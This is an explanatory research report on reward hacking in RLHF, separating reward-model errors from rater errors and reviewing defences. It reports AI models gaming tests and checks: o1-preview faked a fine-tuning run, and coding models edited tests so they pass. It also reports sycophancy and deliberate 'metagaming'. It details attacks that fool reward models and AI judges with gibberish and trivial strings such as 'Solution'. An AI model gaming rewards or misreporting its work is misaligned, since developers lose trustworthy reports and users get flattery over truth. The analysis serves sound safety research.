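# Two kinds of reward hacking, errors of the reward model and errors of the raters, and which defences work against which

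## How human ratings become a training reward

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model earns high reward in training through behaviour that its developers did not want to reward. It is a persistent problem for language models that learn from human ratings. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and train the language model to score well by the predictions. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A response can score higher than it deserves because the predictions are wrong, or because they correctly predict the judgements of people who prefer the worse answer. People often prefer a worse answer when it agrees with them, and giving such answers is called sycophancy.

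RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) divides the training that follows a model's initial training on text into instruction tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes the reward in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective".

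### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how long the wall is. Response A gives the length and adds that nobody can see the wall from the Moon. Response B gives the length but doesn't correct the mistake. The usual method for turning people's opinions of A and B into something a model can train on has a few steps and goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

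Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to produce the starting model. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs in each ranking (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs). The last stage used no human labels. The researchers trained the language model (the "policy", meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) on 31,000 prompts, using only the reward model's scores for its responses as the reward.

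A reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. What links the number to the raters is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. Then

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Solving for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log odds of the preference. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 90% preference gives a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, and an even split gives a gap of zero. The predicted preferences depend only on the gaps, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

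The data record only which response won each comparison. For each pair, the training loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the observed winner. If A wins six times in ten, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.6, so fitting the model produces the reward gap of 0.41. In practice, the reward model does not need ten ratings of the same pair, because it learns which features of text tend to win across many prompts. This makes it useful on responses that nobody has rated, but relying on those features can also lead to errors.

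### Training the policy against the score

The obvious next step would be to push the policy towards the highest score available. Developers hold it back with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is to choose the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

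KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take each response the policy might give, find the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting model did, and average over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical. The weight β sets the price of moving away. For any fixed reward the best policy has an exact form:

policy(response) ∝ starting model(response) × exp(reward / β).

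So the ideal result of training, which real algorithms only approximate, is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted exponentially by score. Suppose the starting model gives only A and B, with equal probability. With β = 1, the score gap of 0.41 makes A 1.5 times as likely as B, so the policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so the policy gives A 98% of the time even though the raters were close to evenly split.

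The same arithmetic applies to responses that the starting model almost never gives. At β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 in the score, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 80%, multiplies a response's odds against the lower-scoring one by e¹⁴, or 1.2 million. A one-in-a-million response with that lead would become more common than the lower-scoring one. If the lead is an error of the reward model, the policy will favour the response because of that error.

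Papers define β differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimization. Below, β itself multiplies the KL penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, DPO, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It fits the policy directly to the comparisons, but it still learns a reward, which is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting model's.

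Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, the starting model writes N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Larger N means stronger optimization. In the two-response example, the user gets B only if all N responses are B, which has probability 1/2ᴺ, or one in 1,024 for N = 10. This probability is the same whether B scores 0.01 or 3 below the other response. Developers can then fine-tune a model on the selected responses.

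The KL divergence of best-of-N from the starting model is commonly given as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If the model has just two possible responses, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. For long texts, where any single response is very improbable, the formula is close to right as long as N is not too large.

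### What the score stands for

Every response has a true value, a rater judgement and a reward-model score. The true value is how good the response is by the developers' considered standard. Nobody observes this value during training. The rater judgement is what the raters say, or would say, about the response under their working conditions. The reward-model score is a prediction of that judgement, and it is the only one of the three used directly to train the policy.

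InstructGPT has examples of both gaps. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". By the researchers' own account, then, the contractors' training judgements did not quite follow the researchers' standard. The contractors also had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the users wanted.

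The reward models picked a contractor's preferred response 72.4% of the time, and 69.6% of the time for contractors whose ratings they had not trained on. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, even a perfect reward model will disagree with 40% of the individual votes. Such an accuracy figure therefore mixes the model's mistakes with ordinary disagreement among people, and it covers only the kinds of responses that were in the data.

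### Optimization changes which responses need scoring

That last limit matters because optimization changes which responses the reward model has to score. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were between responses from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the reward model was fitted and tested mainly on text of that sort. Training the policy then makes some responses far more common. Best-of-N does the same by selection, since a response in the top thousandth by score will seldom be among the four to nine that a contractor ranked. Statisticians call a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on a distribution shift. Here the optimization itself causes the shift, and among equally good responses it favours those that the reward model overrates.

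Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimized against a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized against the smaller models with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N, and scored the results with both the smaller models and the gold model. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

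Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on the same material, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a policy does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones. Here the policy's score improves on new prompts too, but a higher score no longer means that the policy is closer to the goal.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which Rafailov and colleagues justify partly because it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. They note that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-N does for a comparable amount of optimization, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

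The other remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repeated updates as normal in production. New ratings can correct a score that has drifted from what raters think. But they come from the same kind of raters, so any mistake those raters make consistently will also be in the new data.

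### Reward hacking and cheating on a task

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward hackable, relative to a true reward, if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

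Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies includes every way of acting at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models sample their words at random, so in this sense practically every reward model is hackable. A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked in a given training run, though, and training on it can still do a lot of good before it does harm, as the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves illustrates.

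The term has a second common use. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the exploitation of a misspecified reward during training from what it calls task gaming, where a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. In one of its examples, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After some failed attempts, the model rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights, so the result would look fine-tuned.

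This is plainly cheating, but METR's test gave the model no reward for it. METR makes the same point in a footnote, quoted in a comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, and takes the behaviour as evidence that the model had learned in training that cheating is rewarded. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The post points to models that learned to cheat even though their training labels were perfect, and to others that learned it from documents about reward hacking. Reward hacking can also occur without cheating. For example, a reward model that slightly favours the word "genuinely" will produce a policy that overuses it.

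The two often occur together, for instance when a coding model learns in training to pass the tests by tampering with them. An older term, specification gaming, covers both. DeepMind (2020) defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This report separates them because repairing a reward can only remove behaviour that the reward was causing. From here on, reward hacking means exploiting a flawed training reward.

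### Rewards from AI raters, rubrics and tests

Many developers have a language model make the comparisons instead of people, which is cheaper and faster. The mathematics stays the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward then inherits the judging model's blind spots, and that the policy can learn to exploit them.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so no learned reward model is needed. Shapira and colleagues point out that if an automatic checker favours bad answers, someone specified it wrongly, whereas a reward model learned from preferences may favour them because of the preferences themselves. Checkers are also narrow. Wang and colleagues note that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

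Rubrics extend this kind of checking to questions without a single right answer. In the usual set-up, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes it, someone writes a list of criteria for each prompt, a language model grades the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with a judge that gives one overall rating. Their best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that itself scores by rubric, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

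Rubric-based rewards can still be hacked, in two ways that resemble the failures of ordinary RLHF. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in medicine and science that checked the training grader against a panel of three stronger judges. With a weak grader, much of the apparent improvement disappeared when the panel graded the responses. The weak grader had, for example, given full credit for criteria that a response met only in part. A stronger grader reduced this problem but did not help where the rubric omitted an important fault. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who read the answers without it preferred the model from before training.

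## What separates a reward-model error from a rater error

Subtracting a response's true value from its reward-model score gives the size of the mistake in the reward. Bringing in the rater judgement splits that mistake in two:

score − true value = (score − rater judgement) + (rater judgement − true value).

The reward-model error is the reward model's score minus the rater judgement, and the rater error is the rater judgement minus the true value. The two errors add up to the score minus the true value, because the rater judgement cancels. The raters never saw most of the responses that a policy produces, so "rater judgement" here means the average verdict that the same pool of raters would reach with the time, tools and instructions they had when they produced the training data.

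In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied in experiments the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, and named as their main limitation a further mismatch between the labels and "the actual human intent". Some later theory excludes this second mismatch by definition. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a "gold" reward as one that perfectly captures a user's preferences, so the gold reward favours flattery if the user does. The paper analyses what is lost by training on an approximation to that reward.

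Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the three quantities need a common zero and a common unit before we can subtract one from another. Gao and colleagues set the zero by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting model's responses averaged 0, and the example below does the same for all three quantities. Its unit is the log odds of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a lead of 1.0 corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. True value has no natural unit, so a lead of 1.0 in true value means a difference in quality that should win about 73% of the time.

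### A worked example

The user who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon could get four possible responses. The first corrects the belief. The second confirms it and compliments the user on knowing it. The third is a string of unrelated word fragments. The fourth takes six paragraphs to state the wall's correct length. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | True value | Rater judgement | Score | Reward-model error | Rater error | Total error |
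| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest correction | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Flattering falsehood | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Nonsense text | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | +3.4 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Padded answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 |

The flattering falsehood and the padded answer both score 1.3 too high. The raters' error accounts for all of the excess on the flattering falsehood, which the reward model scores a little lower than they do. The raters overrate the padded answer by 0.4, and the reward model adds another 0.9. Only the reward model overrates the nonsense text. The honest correction is the best of the four but has the lowest score, mainly because these raters don't much like corrections.

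Repairing one error can leave the other in charge. If the reward model matched the raters perfectly, the flattering falsehood would come top, with 0.9. If instead the raters judged perfectly and the reward model kept its present errors, the scores would be 0.9 for the honest correction, −0.6 for the flattering falsehood, 1.4 for the nonsense and 1.2 for the padded answer, so the nonsense would win. (A reward model fitted to better ratings would probably make somewhat different errors, but nothing guarantees that they would be smaller.)

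Strong optimization magnifies these errors. The raters put the padded answer only 0.1 ahead of the honest correction, so ideal training at β = 0.1 against a reward model that matched the raters perfectly would multiply the odds of the padded answer over the correction by e, or about 2.7. The actual reward model puts the padded answer 1.1 ahead, so the factor is e¹¹, or about 60,000.

### The endorsement test

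We can tell the two errors apart by asking whether raters would endorse a response's high score if they judged the response themselves, under training conditions. If they wouldn't, the reward model has made an error. If they would, and the response is bad by the developers' considered standard, the raters have made the error. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) draw much the same contrast between long, flattering answers, which can impress even a careful reader, and text that people can recognise as gibberish.

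Developers can run this test by sending the policy's responses back to the raters and comparing the raters' actual win rates with those implied by the differences in reward-model score. In the invented example, the padded answer has a predicted win rate of 75% against the honest correction, but the raters would choose it 52% of the time. A hundred comparisons would usually be enough to detect that difference. For the nonsense text, the predicted rate is 71% and the raters' rate is 7%. For the flattering falsehood, both rates are 57%, so the reward model passes the test, even though the falsehood should win only 18% of the time based on true value.

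Raters in the test have to work under the same conditions as in training. With much more time and access to sources, they might reject the flattering falsehood, but their verdict would no longer show what the reward model was trained to predict.

Measuring reward-model error this way doesn't require knowing the true value. Measuring rater error is harder, because someone has to judge the response better than the raters did. Researchers often use a stronger judge's score as a substitute for true quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that independent noise in such a substitute appears as an error common to every judge under study, because the substitute is subtracted from each judge's score. If the stronger judge overrates a response by 0.5, every other judge seems to have underrated it by an extra 0.5. So when several judges appear to share a bias, the error may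 be in the stronger judge's scores.

### Hard cases

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reprints a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. A rater saw two answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, who had by then replaced Zuma, and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the recorded preference doesn't show which of those qualities mattered.

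A reward model fitted to many pairs like this may give credit for length itself. In Gao and colleagues' account, longer answers are better within the training data, the reward model extends the pattern to all lengths, and optimization then produces answers too long for the pattern to hold. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Raters would not endorse high scores for such answers, so this part of the problem is reward-model error.

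But the raters contribute too. According to Wang and colleagues, people find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Some of the preference for length isn't an error, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs. Lambert similarly argues in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that people value style in general and that it is closely tied to the information itself.

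Suppose raters add 0.2 to their judgement for every 100 words up to 300 and nothing for further words, and the developers would endorse half of this bonus. The reward model, however, has learned to add 0.2 per 100 words without limit. At 300 words, the score and the judgement both include a bonus of 0.6, of which 0.3 is rater error. At 1,000 words, the raters' bonus is still 0.6 but the score's is 2.0, and the difference of 1.4 is reward-model error. A policy that gets steadily longer during training would therefore begin by exploiting the raters and end up mostly exploiting the reward model. Length bias can therefore be classified as one kind of error or the other only for a particular response or stage of training.

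Some false arguments would fool a rater who has five minutes but not the same rater after five hours. If raters had five minutes in training, they would endorse the high score, so the error is theirs. Such an argument could have the same numbers as the flattering falsehood, with a true value of −0.5, a judgement of 0.9 and a score of 0.8. If the developers now allow five hours per response, the judgement falls to −0.5 and the rater error disappears. The old reward model still gives the argument 0.8, so the whole gap of 1.3 between the score and the true value is now reward-model error.

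The same response with the same score can change category, and the change affects whether the developers can fix the mistake by refitting the reward model. Collecting more five-minute labels would only have confirmed the mistake, whereas refitting on five-hour labels can remove it. Each five-hour label takes 60 times as much of the raters' time.

**AI raters.** When a language model makes the comparisons and developers train a separate reward model on them, the formula still applies, with the language model as the rater. When the language model's own scores are the reward, the score and the rater judgement are the same number, so the reward-model error is zero by definition, even if meaningless text gets a high score. This is unhelpful because the judge is itself a trained model that a policy can attack. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding the word "Solution", or just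 a colon, could get high scores from such judges regardless of the answer's quality.

The way out is to add the people whom the AI rater replaces:

score − true value = (score − AI judgement) + (AI judgement − human judgement) + (human judgement − true value).

The human judgement here is what people would say if they had the AI rater's instructions. If the AI rater gives a high mark to a response that is just a colon, the error falls in the middle term and behaves like a reward-model error, because people would reject the response and their verdicts could in principle correct the rater. If the AI rater gives flattery high marks because the people whose ratings shaped it like flattery, the error is in the last term, and asking those people again won't help. The endorsement test is therefore worth running twice for an AI rater, once with the AI and once with people.

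A coding model that edits the tests so that they always pass can get full reward with no rater or reward model involved. A reward-model error is a wrong prediction of what people would say, and new ratings can correct it. A test doesn't predict what people would say, so this case isn't a reward-model error, even though the developers would reject the pass if they saw the edit. The edited test correctly reports the result of the check that the coding model put in place of the original.

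Editing tests is closest to what *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls "metric manipulation", which means setting a measure directly without affecting anything else. The paper's example is a teacher who changes grades. The grades go up, but the students have learned nothing more, and the grades no longer measure learning. Better ratings of students' work would not help if the teacher could still change the grades afterwards. Edited tests therefore fit neither kind of error, and the direct remedy is to keep the tests where the policy can't alter them.

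If a model edits the tests and a human reviewer approves the work without noticing, the approval is a rater error. If the model leaves the tests alone and passes one that was too weak from the start, whoever wrote that test made the mistake.

### Errors of preference and errors of competence

Raters make an error of preference when they see accurately what a response is like but favour something in it that the developers don't want to reward. They may enjoy a compliment, for example, while knowing that it is a compliment. Raters make an error of competence when they want the same thing as the developers but miss a fault in the response. Wang and colleagues mention causes of both errors without separating them: people may systematically prefer responses that affirm their views, and they struggle to assess complex answers. Gao and colleagues' example of a mismatch between labels and intent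 is an error of competence, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

An experimenter can separate raters' errors of competence from their errors of preference by telling them the fact they may have missed and asking them to judge again. In the invented example, the raters give the flattering falsehood 0.9. Suppose they learn that nobody can see the wall from the Moon, but still give it 0.1 because they like its tone. The error of competence is the drop of 0.8, and the error of preference is the remaining difference of 0.6 between their new score and the true value of −0.5.

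Many sycophantic answers probably succeed both because raters miss a mistake and because they enjoy the flattery, since a rater who is pleased to be told they are right has little reason to check the claim. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because more time, a search engine or an expert can help a rater find a mistake but won't make flattery less pleasant. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking*, suspects that a model that learns from real users will probably always find it easier to flatter them than to solve their problems. If so, the problem will remain however much better raters get at spotting errors.

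Developers can also cause rater errors through their instructions, as OpenAI did when it told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first in labelling training data. Developers can fix such errors by rewriting the instructions, which is much cheaper than retraining raters or hiring experts.

### Other ways of classifying reward hacking

Wang and colleagues, whose survey comes from Fudan University, treat the gap between objective and reward as a single undivided difference and classify hacks by what the policy exploits. They have four levels:

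- Feature-level hacks exploit surface features that tend to earn high scores, such as length, politeness and agreement.
- Representation-level hacks satisfy the evaluator while skipping the work, for instance by inventing the reasoning behind an answer.
- Evaluator-level hacks exploit the blind spots of a reward model or judge.
- Environment-level hacks interfere with tests, logs or tools.

This classification has a place for edited tests, which the two-part formula lacks, and it describes an escalation as models become more capable. But it puts padding and sycophancy together on the feature level, although new ratings might correct much of the padding and reinforce the sycophancy. Sycophancy can also come from either kind of error. Wang and colleagues distinguish a surface form, in which the model inserts phrases such as "you're right that", from a deeper form, in which it builds arguments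 around the user's beliefs and leaves out the evidence against them. If a reward model rewards such phrases even where they make no sense, raters would not endorse the score, and the sycophancy comes from a reward-model error.

John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, has proposed a division closer to statistics. His talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Lambert lists three errors from the talk: approximation error, where the reward model can't fit the preferences perfectly; estimation error, where it has overfitted its training set; and optimization error, where the policy has trained too hard against it.

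Approximation error and estimation error are both parts of reward-model error. A larger reward model should reduce approximation error, and more comparisons should reduce estimation error. Gao and colleagues found that both changes improved the gold score, but their gold model supplied the labels and also set the standard of quality, so there was no rater error that either change could have left in place. Optimization error concerns how far training moves the policy, so it can worsen both reward-model errors and rater errors. None of these three terms covers raters who prefer the wrong thing. Lambert raises that problem separately, asking about the limits of optimizing for what data contractors intend when downstream users may want something else. Lambert also considers it unsettled which errors cause the failures seen in practice.

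Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants by how the measure fails. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, with independent, normally distributed value and noise. The share of an apparent gain that is real is then

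variance of value / (variance of value + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. More optimization still helps on average in this model, so the model can't explain why the gold score in their experiments eventually fell. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimization reaches responses unlike those where the measure and the goal were related.

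In the causal variant, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. Gao and colleagues again give length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer without adding information doesn't improve it. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals works against the measure.

These variants apply to both errors, because the score is a measure of the raters' judgement and the raters' judgement is a measure of true value. Nonsense text that scores highly is an extremal failure of the reward model. An unusually persuasive false argument could be an extremal failure of the raters, if convincing arguments in ordinary text are mostly correct. A developer who knows the variant therefore knows how the measure failed, but not whether to correct the reward model or the raters' judgement.

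The adversarial variant is the most disputed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the category is too broad to be very useful and, more tentatively, that it is defined by agents, whereas regressional and extremal failures are defined statistically. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports many cases this year that look deliberate and premeditated, some with explicit "metagaming" in the models' written reasoning. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against assigning any of the four labels from symptoms alone. They say one needs evidence of the mechanism, and a model's written plan to exploit a test is better evidence of that than a suspiciously high score.

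Two papers from 2026 classify errors by their consequences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* distinguishes a bad response that outscores the best one, which can lead to reward hacking, from a bad response with a middling score. A middling score can still do harm, because the policy may stall near that response on its way to better ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* separates errors that only one judge makes from errors that all the judges share. Disagreement among judges can reveal only the first kind. Reward models trained on the same ratings will tend to share the raters' errors, but they may also share mistakes that no rater would make, so a shared error isn't necessarily a rater error.

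Millidge classifies hacks by how complex they are compared with the behaviour the developers want. His example of a high-complexity hack is an odd sequence of movements in an Atari game that triggers a bug and gives an enormous score. The sequence is hard to describe and works nowhere else. Editing the test file is a low-complexity hack, since it takes one short rule and works in almost any coding task. Millidge argues that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, so larger models and more varied training should make high-complexity hacks rarer, while low-complexity hacks will persist because they are simpler than doing the work. He presents this as early thinking and had not tested it.

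If he is right, the distinction predicts which hacks will survive as models grow, which the two-part formula can't do. But simple and complicated strategies don't correspond to the two kinds of error. Flattering everyone is a simple strategy that exploits raters, and adding bullet points to every answer may be an equally simple one that exploits a reward model. Inventing a different subtle flaw for each false proof is complicated, but it also exploits rater error if the raters accept the proofs.

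## Adversarial inputs to reward models, and training against them

An adversarial input is a response, found by search or by training a model to produce it, that a reward model scores highly although raters would reject it. By the endorsement test, its excess score is a reward-model error. A reward model can do well on its test set and still be vulnerable to many such inputs.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses has a feature that earns an absurdly high score. A test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and one would barely change the measured accuracy. Best-of-N with N = 10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one, and will then select it. Test accuracy measures how often the reward model is wrong, so it can miss the rare, highly overrated responses that optimization favours.

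*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, gives one reason why the scores can be absurd and not just slightly off. Modern neural networks typically extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so a score that rises with some feature in the data keeps rising without limit as the feature becomes extreme. The data also don't fully determine the reward model, so models trained on the same comparisons can behave very differently on unfamiliar text, as Zhang and colleagues note.

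Leike and colleagues reprint an early example from Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train an agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues called the question of whether developers can overcome this in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

### How much optimization a reward model can take

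The experiments by Gao and colleagues turned such examples into curves. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score then followed

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N, and d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a describes the early benefit of optimization and b the later harm. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

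The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much fresh ratings help. If developers cover the same distance d in k equal stages and refit the reward model on fresh ratings before each stage, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

They also found no clean formula for the benefit of extra comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true quality over the starting model can't exceed

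σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model the developers learn nothing about any others. The expected best of n draws from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of ln n.

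Extra comparisons therefore help little. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 37%. The amount of optimization worth doing, measured in KL divergence, grows roughly with ln(pM), so ten times as much data adds only 2.3. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in the smallest reward model's peak gain. A curve in ln M fit almost as well, but one in the square root of M explained only 80%.

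Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiments with about a third of the labels reversed at random, and found the same slow growth. Random disagreement among raters therefore has little effect on this growth, but the experiments did not test a mistake that all the raters share.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to get higher scores from the reward model. They changed the language model's output tokens before the reward model received them, so the text being scored no longer had to be natural language. The attack needed only the reward model's scores.

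GPT-5's answers to 100 test prompts scored 17.5 on average. Gibberish produced by two ways of changing the tokens averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response, a jumble of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages, scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. If we read differences in score as Bradley–Terry log odds, the second method's average lead of 26.3 implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that raters would prefer the gibberish.

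These reward models usually give nonsense low scores, but optimization can find rare exceptions. Unfamiliar text alone can't explain the high scores, because random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and none beat GPT-5. In the more successful version of the attack, the scrambled text averaged −18 before training began. A similar reward model built on Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, so an ordinary training run might never produce such gibberish. Suppose the starting model gives each of the response's 2,048 tokens a one-in-three chance. The whole response has a probability of about e⁻²²⁵⁰. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 26 multiplies its odds by e²⁶⁰, far too little to matter. At β = 0.01 the factor is e²⁶⁰⁰, and the ideal policy would write almost nothing else. Even then, a real algorithm would probably miss this response, because it can reinforce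 only what the policy produces. The gibberish is good evidence that a top-ranked reward model contains enormous errors, but weaker evidence that normal training will exploit them.

### AI judges and trivial phrases

Training can find an exploit much more easily if it is short and resembles normal text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across one by accident while training a policy on questions with known answers. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked correct.

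The researchers then tried ten such strings, some of them a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 67% of the time on average. Leading commercial models of the time had lower average rates, with 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6% for o1. But each of those three accepted at least one string more than 35% of the time on at least one question set.

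Larger judges weren't safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged well and made few false acceptances, but the false-acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. For the 72-billion model, this cut the rate from 51% to 5% on one set of general questions but raised it from 88% to 96% on school arithmetic.

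Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 labelled judgements and added 20,000 examples in which the response was only the first sentence of a solution, labelled "incorrect". None of the ten test strings was among them. A 7-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on this data accepted the strings 0.1% of the time and agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. Fine-tuning on the original 160,000 judgements alone had already reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the added examples mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

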